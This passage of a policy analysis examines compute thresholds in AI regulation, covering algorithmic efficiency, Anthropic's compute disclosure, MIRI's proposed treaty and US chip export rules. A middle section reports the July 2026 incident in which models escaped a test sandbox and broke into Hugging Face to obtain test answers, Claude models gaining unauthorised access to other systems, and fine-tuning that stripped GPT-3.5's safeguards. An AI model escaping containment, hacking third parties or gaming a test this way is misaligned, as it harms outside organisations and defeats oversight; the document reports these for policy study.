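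Distilling a large model into a smaller one transfers ability with even less compute. An open model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the same mathematics competition after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. A model of the same size scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. The EU recital counts the compute a provider spends on generating synthetic training data, but this helps less when another company owns the larger model. New York has dropped the provision that would have covered distilled models.

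Fine-tuning also lets a developer start from another developer's pretrained model and use compute only for the changes. Ansari credits Pistillo and Villalobos with identifying this as one of four ways to stay below a training threshold, along with reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model and using more compute at inference. Heim and Koessler had considered compute fairly hard to evade, since a developer who uses less of it will generally get a weaker model. That reasoning holds for a developer who trains from scratch with a fixed method, but much less for one who can download a strong model and continue training it.

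The highest estimates of algorithmic progress include most of these effects together. In December 2025 the AI governance researcher Aaron Scher combined Epoch AI's figures for training compute with a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each level on the index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them to estimate how quickly the required compute fell. It fell sixtyfold a year by a weighted average across the levels, and sixteenfold by the median. Scher called the work a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

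The estimates of threefold and sixtyfold differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how efficiently models learn to predict text, over eleven years. Scher measured how much less training compute newer models needed to match abilities that older ones already had, over about two years and by any means, including distillation and training aimed at the tests. Scher's figure is more relevant to a regulator worried that a known dangerous ability will spread. His method is a poor guide to when a new ability will first appear, because nobody can distil from a model that doesn't exist yet.

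### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. This made it harder to believe that low-compute methods mattered mainly for models chasing the leaders, while the leaders themselves kept training far above that level. According to IT之家, McCandlish added that some of the models used much less, that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not simply from more compute. He expects that as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, ability may rise faster even if training runs hardly grow.

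In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. This rules out the easiest way to explain the figure away, that Anthropic had counted only pretraining.

McCandlish did not give a total for any model or say which ones were below 10^26. Anthropic releases small, cheap models as well as large ones, so "most" could be below 10^26 even if the largest are not. In a reply to the same post, Vladimir Nesov, who writes often about the scale of AI training, read the statement as consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. His figures for individual models are guesses, but his reading of the statement is sound. If those models are above 10^26, the threshold in state law would still cover Anthropic's most powerful models.

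The disclosure shows that a leading developer can do frontier work on both sides of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. This is closer to what Hooker predicted than to the view of Heim and Koessler, who expected the relation between compute and risk to shift gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. The disclosure doesn't show that a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP was the best in the world when Anthropic released it, because a model can advance the frontier in one respect, such as ability at a given price, without being the most capable overall.

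McCandlish said compute remains an important basis for AI development, and Anthropic's proposal would keep a compute threshold at a lower level. But he wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

### From general ability to dangerous ability

Some dangerous skills are hard to separate from useful ones. A model that can find unknown flaws in a program for its owner to repair can also find them for an attacker. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California Assembly background paper for a hearing in August, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser in controlled tests that spring. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27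 years. At least for cyberattacks, the dangerous skill seems to come with general programming skill.

General models have also become good at answering some questions relevant to making biological weapons. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues tested models and virologists on practical problems that arise in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% of the questions right, while the experts averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. A compute threshold for general models is somewhat useful here, because this skill has improved along with broad scientific ability.

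The danger of a specialised biological model depends a great deal on its training data. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the general thresholds in Europe and California. Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses are harmless to people, and Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data as a precaution. If one model were trained on bacteria and another on human pathogens, using the same number of operations, regulators could tell them apart only by examining the data.

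The biological threshold of 10^23 operations in President Biden's revoked order would have covered Evo 2. The state laws that copied the order's general threshold omitted this one. Heim and Koessler accepted that some models trained with little compute could pose serious risks, and thought that laws not aimed at general-purpose AI would deal with part of the problem. That seems reasonable, but it depends on legislators passing those other laws.

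### From dangerous ability to harm

High scores on virology questions don't mean that a beginner with a chatbot can make a virus. In the summer of 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the models tested are now more than a year old, so the result is weak reassurance about the models of 2026.

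A model's danger also depends on its safeguards, whose strength has little to do with training compute. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Heim and Koessler listed other influences on harm that training compute cannot measure, such as how many people want to misuse AI and how well institutions can cope with an attack. They also pointed out that more capable models attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so a failure does more damage even when no one misuses the model.

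The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much a model's danger can depend on circumstances. According to the California Assembly, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them already public, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected their isolated test environment to the internet, and used it to get out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into part of its systems to get them. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. It said most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but the models found the gaps in its defences much faster than any human would.

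Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after somebody had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. Both companies' incidents involved a model with dangerous skills and a faulty test environment, and training compute affects only the model's skills.

The compute threshold alone is also hard to blame for California's law missing the Hugging Face break-in. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". McCandlish blamed the compute threshold, but the reporting duty also depends on the harm done. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so both could have been well above the compute threshold without changing the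 outcome. Senator Wiener says Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047, which had the same compute threshold but would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in ways that raised the risk of critical harm, before the harm occurred. This difference seems to matter more in the Hugging Face case than the amount of training compute.

California's advisers had warned against relying on compute alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote after the veto of SB 1047, accepted compute as an easy initial filter. According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, the report objected that a compute-based definition ignores how people use a model, and called for early risk evaluations and assessments of later effects.

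In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency followed with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California's announcement of the report, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), justifies the proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The agency recommended baseline state standards, independent testing during training and development as well as at release, wider incident reporting, and the power to order an immediate shutdown. Most of these measures would have addressed an insecure test environment more directly than a different compute threshold would.

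*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious as models improve. If that is right, more capable models cause more harm on average, even though any single case depends on safeguards, test environments and luck. A year of incidents supports this link but is too little evidence to estimate how much the danger grows with each tenfold increase in compute.

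### Who gets there first

Algorithms that reduce the compute needed for training help large developers as well as small ones. In 2023 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguished two effects of better algorithms. More developers can reach any given level of ability, and every developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has. Suppose a dangerous ability would take 10^27 FLOP with present methods, and one company can use 10^26 FLOP for training and another 10^24. A tenfold improvement in methods would let the first company develop the ability, while the second would still need a further hundredfold improvement. The company with the most compute therefore tends to develop a dangerous ability first, and a regulator watching it gets some warning before the ability spreads.

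How much warning depends on the pace of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 16 times (Scher's median) | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 times (Scher's weighted average) | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

In the example, the poorer company would be about four years behind at the slowest rate and just over one year behind at the fastest. The real delay could be longer if the leader keeps its methods secret, or shorter if others can distil or steal its model.

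Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT in 2025 suggests that large developers gain even more than this arithmetic implies. They retrained models with and without the main innovations from 2012 to 2023 and found that most of the total gain came from changes that help more as compute grows, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress for small models had been much slower than the usual estimates suggest. If that pattern continues, a developer with few chips will gain less from a new method than one with a hundred thousand.

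This is a good argument for watching the companies with the most chips, but a weaker one for setting a threshold on any single training run, because a company with a huge number of chips may use most of them for experiments or for serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. Anthropic could also be among the first to reach a new ability with a training run of less than 10^26 FLOP.

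The disclosure has also worried supporters of international limits on AI. backslashN pointed to a proposal called Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public and rely on governments to monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train them. Nesov answered that this depends on the scale at which the most dangerous abilities appear. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is a guess, and methods developed since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a rival using those methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. That would take 29,000 H100s running for a hundred days, though another year of better methods would reduce the number considerably.

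## How can a compute threshold be derived from a level of risk?

None of the thresholds now in law came from a published estimate of how much compute a dangerous model needs. A lawmaker who wanted one that did would have to work backwards from harm: decide how much harm is tolerable and how likely it may be, name the abilities that would take the risk past that level, estimate the least training compute that could produce them, and then lower the figure to allow for better methods and for error. The arithmetic at the end fits in one line:

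T = C / (m × g^t)

Let C be the estimated least compute needed for a dangerous model. If that amount falls by a factor of g each year, the rule has to last t years without revision, and m is a safety margin, then the threshold is T = C / (g^t × m). For example, if C is 10^26 FLOP, g is 3, t is 2 and m is 10, the threshold is 10^26 / 90, or about 10^24 FLOP. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, it drops to 10^23 FLOP. These inputs are illustrative, and C in particular is a placeholder, because nobody has shown where dangerous abilities begin.

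### Evidence and judgement in the inputs

How much harm to tolerate is a political and moral choice. SB 53 describes the size of the harm it is meant to prevent but sets no limit on its probability. A state that accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an event each year could leave unrestricted some models that a state with a one-in-a-million limit would have to restrict.

Researchers have more evidence about abilities, because they can test whether a model answers virology questions or breaks into computers. They cannot yet say how much a given score raises the chance of an attack, so the list of abilities depends on experts' judgement about what attackers currently lack.

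C is the hardest input to estimate. If a model shows a dangerous ability, the compute used to train it is an upper limit on C. A harmless model trained with the same compute provides much less information about C, because another developer with better methods might have produced the ability with that amount.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, considered using scaling laws to derive a threshold and found them inadequate. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says the main obstacle is that scaling laws predict a model's loss, which is hard to translate into what the model can do. Researchers have tried to connect the two through benchmark scores, or by asking how hard it would be to tell a model's writing from a person's. A benchmark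 helps only if it resembles the real task, and few do.

For g, the published estimates run from threefold to sixtyfold a year, depending on what they measure. The choice matters more the longer a rule has to last. With C at 10^26 and a margin of 10, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Rule lasts 1 year | Rule lasts 2 years | Rule lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
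| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^20 |
| 16 times | 6 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^19 |

The last figure is about seven hours of computation on a single H100 at 40% utilisation. No government could enforce a threshold that low, and efficiency gains probably can't continue at that pace for five years. But the table does show how a threshold fixed in statute stops matching the risk it was set for as training becomes more efficient.

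The safety margin has to cover both errors in C and improvements made after the main training run. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues cite estimates that such improvements can be worth five to 30 times as much training compute, and suggest a "safety buffer" for that reason. These improvements alone could therefore use up a margin of 10, leaving nothing to cover errors in C. They also suggest lower thresholds for open models, at least for some duties, because other people can train these models further and the developer cannot recall them.

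Existing laws can be checked by running the formula in reverse. With the same margin, a two-year life and threefold yearly gains, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP makes sense only if dangerous models need about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^25 only if they need about 9 × 10^26. Supporters of either threshold could defend the value of C it implies or argue for a smaller margin, but so far they have mostly not been asked to.

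### MIRI's ban at 10^24

MIRI has made the most explicit attempt to base a compute threshold on danger. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval in advance, and an international body could monitor and pause these runs. People could keep using models that predate the treaty, but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. MIRI accepts that nobody can stop people from using models that are already public, and intends only to prevent large modifications. Its *Summary* (May 2026) keeps all three numbers.

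These limits are far below the frontier. MIRI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would forbid training either again. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The treaty allows for exemptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

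MIRI would prefer to limit AI abilities directly, but it fears that by the time anyone can test a dangerous model, the model may be impossible to contain. It wants the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, and it accepts that too low a limit would lose a great deal of value. It also says that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research on its own, so it has no value for C in the formula.

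MIRI instead argues for 10^24 as a precaution. It says that a driver in thick fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake hard, and there were signs that the danger from AI might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. There were anecdotes of AI speeding up research inside the companies, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI also expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, and the compute needed for any given ability to fall by at least a factor of three each year in the meantime.

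MIRI calls the result a gamble. The treaty relies on 10^24 FLOP being too little for superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when it takes effect. Some evidence supports this, since developers had already trained dozens of models with more than ten times that much compute, and MIRI judged that even the frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The treaty also restricts research into better methods, and inspectors would check that monitored runs used only algorithms from before the treaty. The limits could therefore still fail if researchers illegally discover methods that make 10^22 FLOP enough. That depends on how well governments can suppress research that needs few chips and leaves little trace, and MIRI offers no comparable evidence that they can.

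Enforcement mattered less in the choice. The lower limit is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident. But MIRI concedes that 1,000 chips are much harder to notice than 100,000, and that governments probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as the treaty's cut-off of 16 H100s. It calculates that a cluster of that size, running at full speed, would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. At 40% utilisation, the run would take almost five years.

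When MIRI posted its reasoning on LessWrong, one reader objected that 10^24 FLOP was far below anything current regulators consider frontier or systemic, so politicians might dismiss it. The same reader thought existing thresholds reflected political feasibility more than safety analysis, and hoped the proposal would succeed. MIRI agreed that its post could contribute on safety analysis. Another reader thought superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 27 hours. No treaty could enforce a limit that low, so a sensible plan should not depend on enforcing it.

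The second objection exposes a weakness in the fog argument, which gives a reason to limit compute but doesn't determine what the limit should be. It supports 10^23 or 10^22 just as well as 10^24. MIRI doesn't go lower because a lower limit would forbid valuable AI and be difficult to enforce. Its threshold is therefore a compromise between the danger and these drawbacks, though MIRI has quantified neither.

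The number also predates the treaty. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a moratorium at 10^24 FLOP in October 2023. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since then, 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, which is more than was used to train GPT-4. Anyone who thought 10^24 was the right limit in 2023 should want a much lower one now, unless they have become less worried about the kind of model that 10^24 FLOP could produce then.

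Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP makes the problem worse for MIRI. In backslashN's thread about it, a reader called 2001zhaozhao inferred that frontier models need less compute than people had thought and that better algorithms are easier to find. The first lowers C and the second raises g, so both lower the threshold. The reader was discussing a different proposal, Plan A, and concluded that secret projects would be easier than its designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. The same applies to MIRI's treaty, although its restrictions on research would slow algorithmic progress if they worked.

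### Missed dangers and needless burdens

MIRI's willingness to ban so much comes from how it weighs two kinds of mistake, leaving out a dangerous model and covering a harmless one. Covering models of a given size is worthwhile if

p × e × L > B

where p is the chance that such a model is dangerous, L is the loss it would then cause, e is the share of that loss the rule would prevent, and B is the burden of the rule for each model, including the value of anything it stops people from building.

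In an invented example, the loss L is $1 billion, the amount of damage named in California's law. A reporting duty might cost $1 million per model and prevent 5% of the loss, because officials would sometimes act on a report in time. It would be worth its cost if the chance of danger were above 2%. A ban might prevent 90% of the loss but destroy $300 million worth of useful products, so it would be worth its cost only if the chance were above about 33%. If larger models are more likely to be dangerous, the ban should start at a much higher level of compute than the reporting duty.

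If the possible loss rises to $1 trillion, the same ban pays for itself at a chance of one in 3,000. MIRI is worried about the end of humanity, and on that scale almost any probability justifies almost any burden. This is how MIRI can propose banning runs a hundredth the size of those that President Biden's order only required companies to report. In 2025, Pistillo and colleagues judged that general-purpose models smaller than the frontier had not yet posed extreme risks, so a threshold below the frontier was not yet warranted. MIRI agrees that those models were not yet dangerous in the sense it cares about. The two disagree mainly about how large a burden is justified to protect against the models that come next.

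The margin m in the formula for T should reflect how errors are weighed. If C is 10^26 FLOP and gains are threefold a year for two years, a cautious margin of 100 for a reporting duty gives a threshold of about 10^23. A ban with no margin would start at about 10^25. Several proposals have likewise set lower thresholds for duties than for bans. Pistillo and colleagues describe one from 2023 by Nicolas Moës and Frank Ryan of the Future Society, a policy organisation, in which some duties began at 10^21 FLOP and others at 10^23, with a possible prohibition above 10^26.

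A reporting duty also produces information. Under MIRI's treaty, the technical body would learn from runs between 10^22 and 10^24 how AI was developing, and could adjust the limits accordingly. A ban provides no evidence of whether the models it prevents would have been harmless.

Lowering a reporting threshold still has a safety drawback, because officials can read only so many reports. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover more. If officials spend only an hour on each report, they may overlook an important one.

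### Fixed, revised and relative thresholds

The number of models a threshold covers depends on whether the threshold changes over time. A fixed threshold, like California's, stays the same until the legislature passes a new law. A regulator could instead revise the threshold on a schedule, or the law could define it relative to the largest training run so far, for instance as a tenth of that run's compute.

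Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed fixed and relative thresholds up to 2028. They first projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They then assigned 30% to 40% of it to training released models and divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts follow, with the range they considered 90% likely in brackets.

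| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a tenfold range of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns of forecasts are running totals and the last is a yearly count, so subtracting one year's median from the next in the first two makes them roughly comparable. In 2028, a fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover about 48 new models and one of 10^26 about 34, compared with 15 for the relative threshold. A regulator could also keep the number of covered models steady by raising a fixed threshold on a schedule. Kumar and Manning expected 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 by the end of 2028, so a tenfold increase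 over those two years would leave the total about the same.

A steady workload is a good reason to choose a relative threshold if the aim is to watch the leading developers, but a relative threshold does little to stop known dangers from spreading. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown by a factor of four to five a year, and a relative threshold rises with it. A threshold based on a fixed level of danger has to fall by a factor of at least three a year as methods improve. The gap between the two thresholds therefore grows by a factor of 12 to 15 every year. A model large enough to need watching one year can fall below the relative threshold the next, just as it becomes cheaper to copy.

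Relative thresholds also make it hard for developers to plan, since a rival's training run can change the threshold halfway through their own. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time. Erben and colleagues also point out that a leading laboratory could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. Announcing one very large run would raise it for everyone, including for the laboratory's own smaller models.

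Scheduled reviews have a similar weakness, because developers can time their releases around them. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that can change the threshold whenever the evidence changes, though this would give developers less certainty. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so can bring in many older and weaker models. A law could avoid much of this problem by covering only models trained after a certain date.

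Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that such a body could run a broad set of tests on new models and adjust the threshold whenever one matched an earlier result with less compute. It would keep a large margin because the tests are imprecise. This seems clearly better than guessing future efficiency, because it relies on measurements of recent efficiency. Some writers would build the adjustment into the law by stating the threshold in a particular year's operations, much as governments index payments to inflation. If efficiency triples each year, 10^25 operations in 2023 terms would be about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to calculate the index. They also report a survey in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval, so even a simple deadline would probably help.

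### The forecasts and the record

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the real counts fell within their 90% ranges every time, though sometimes near the edge. Their forecast of 45 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025 also looks fairly close on early data. By about the middle of that year, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models and could not rule out another 22. On its list, only Grok 3 (about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP) had estimates above 10^26.

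Kumar and Manning forecast 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI forecast around 30, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. There is no good public count to compare these with, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the true number is towards the low end. Both forecasts assumed that developers would keep putting more compute into their largest models as more became available, whereas Anthropic apparently got much of its recent progress from better algorithms.

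The disclosure also casts doubt on the counts. When a developer publishes too little about a language model, Epoch AI often estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For models whose compute is known, these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method tends to overestimate the compute used by unusually efficient developers. It put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the real figure was 1.0 × 10^24. If Anthropic is as efficient as it believes, some of the Claude models on the list may have used less compute than estimated.

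This would affect a relative threshold most, because setting one requires knowing the size of the largest run. Vladimir Nesov guesses that the model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. He had previously expected 6 × 10^27 FLOP for a frontier model of that year. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP under the first guess and 6 × 10^26 FLOP under the second. A regulator without access to Anthropic's records could not tell which was right.

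## Which chips and computing clusters have rules singled out?

Chip makers publish how fast their chips are, so a regulator can check a chip's speed without seeing a laboratory's training records. Some rules therefore use a hardware threshold, which is a limit on the performance of a chip or the size of a cluster. The most detailed are in American export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. Its list of controlled goods gives these chips the code 3A090, and a seller needs a licence to export any chip that meets the description.

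### How export rules score a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, which is 3.3 times the limit of 4,800. With 8-bit numbers, the chip is twice as fast but the bit length is halved, so its TPP barely changes. TPP therefore avoids the factor-of-two errors that come from assuming the wrong number format.

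BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's silicon made with advanced processes. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4. Without this measure, a maker could split one large processor into several small ones, keep each below 4,800 TPP, and package them side by side.

Since November 2023, the stricter part of 3A090 has covered chips with either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Another part covers weaker data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

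BIS seems to have set its main limits just below the specifications of Nvidia's A100, which was already on sale and has a TPP of 4,992 and a density of 6.0. That is a sensible way to stop sales of a particular product, but it doesn't involve estimating how much computing power is dangerous.

### Chips made to fit the rules

The 2022 version of the rule covered a chip only if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, so powerful chips with slower links were exempt. The A100's links ran at exactly 600 GB/s. In November 2022, within weeks of the rule, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. The H800, a version of the H100 with the same reduction, followed in March 2023.

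The rules limited the links between chips because large training runs need fast communication, but good engineering can make up for much of the lost speed. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, its rival to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

BIS closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping link speed from the definition and adding density. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the revision also required sellers to notify BIS before exporting some chips that performed just below the limit, and exempted chips for consumer uses. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2.

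| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's processing speed, so it is a poor chip for training. But it has higher memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its own memory. This makes it well suited to inference, when a trained model answers questions, because bandwidth often matters more than processing speed for that work. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer.

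*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that technical thresholds are always imperfect but can still work. It says the 2023 revision covered the relevant chips well enough that buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. That seems fair for training chips. The argument fits the H20 less well, because that chip was a legal workaround to the 2023 revision and was useful for inference.

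When a rule sets a fixed technical threshold, chip designers can stay within it and improve anything it doesn't cover. Designers could meet the 2022 rule by slowing the links between chips, and the 2023 rule didn't limit memory bandwidth. BIS responds by revising its rules often, and it can issue an interim rule that takes effect at once. State legislatures and treaty members would have to update their thresholds just as often, but they move much more slowly. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that countries using such thresholds in an international agreement would have to renegotiate them continually.

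### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration tried to extend the chip rules to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* required licences for exports of advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for allies and small orders. It also controlled exports of model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. The weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The framework therefore combined a hardware threshold with the compute threshold from Biden's earlier executive order.

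The Framework also used the total TPP of a buyer's chips, whereas earlier rules scored each chip separately. Under the exception for small orders, a recipient could get up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, equal to 1,700 H100s, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), which describes these amounts as posing no significant national security risk. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 170 days. Some buyers in allied countries had to certify that they would not pass the chips on. JD Supra reports that BIS had to receive the certificate before any shipment above 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

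The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Framework, and BIS formally rescinded most of it, including the control on model weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Sales to China and rented computing

BIS loosened the terms for China in January 2026. It said it would consider licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, if the seller met certain conditions. Its two examples were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS again set the limits close to a specific product's specifications, this time to allow its sale. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, well above the limit.

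Few chips seem to have shipped as a result. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, July 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licences but that deliveries remained negligible, with officials in Washington and Beijing scrutinising the trade. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve sales faster. By 18 November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A limit of 21,000 TPP is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power China was actually buying from Nvidia.

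Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) stressed that a company headquartered in China needs a licence to obtain the chips even through an office elsewhere. But BIS had taken the view since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

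A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that opening. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work through digital links count as one. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

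The limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s. It works much like a cluster threshold and has a similar weakness, since a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without exceeding it.

### Military aims and catastrophic risk

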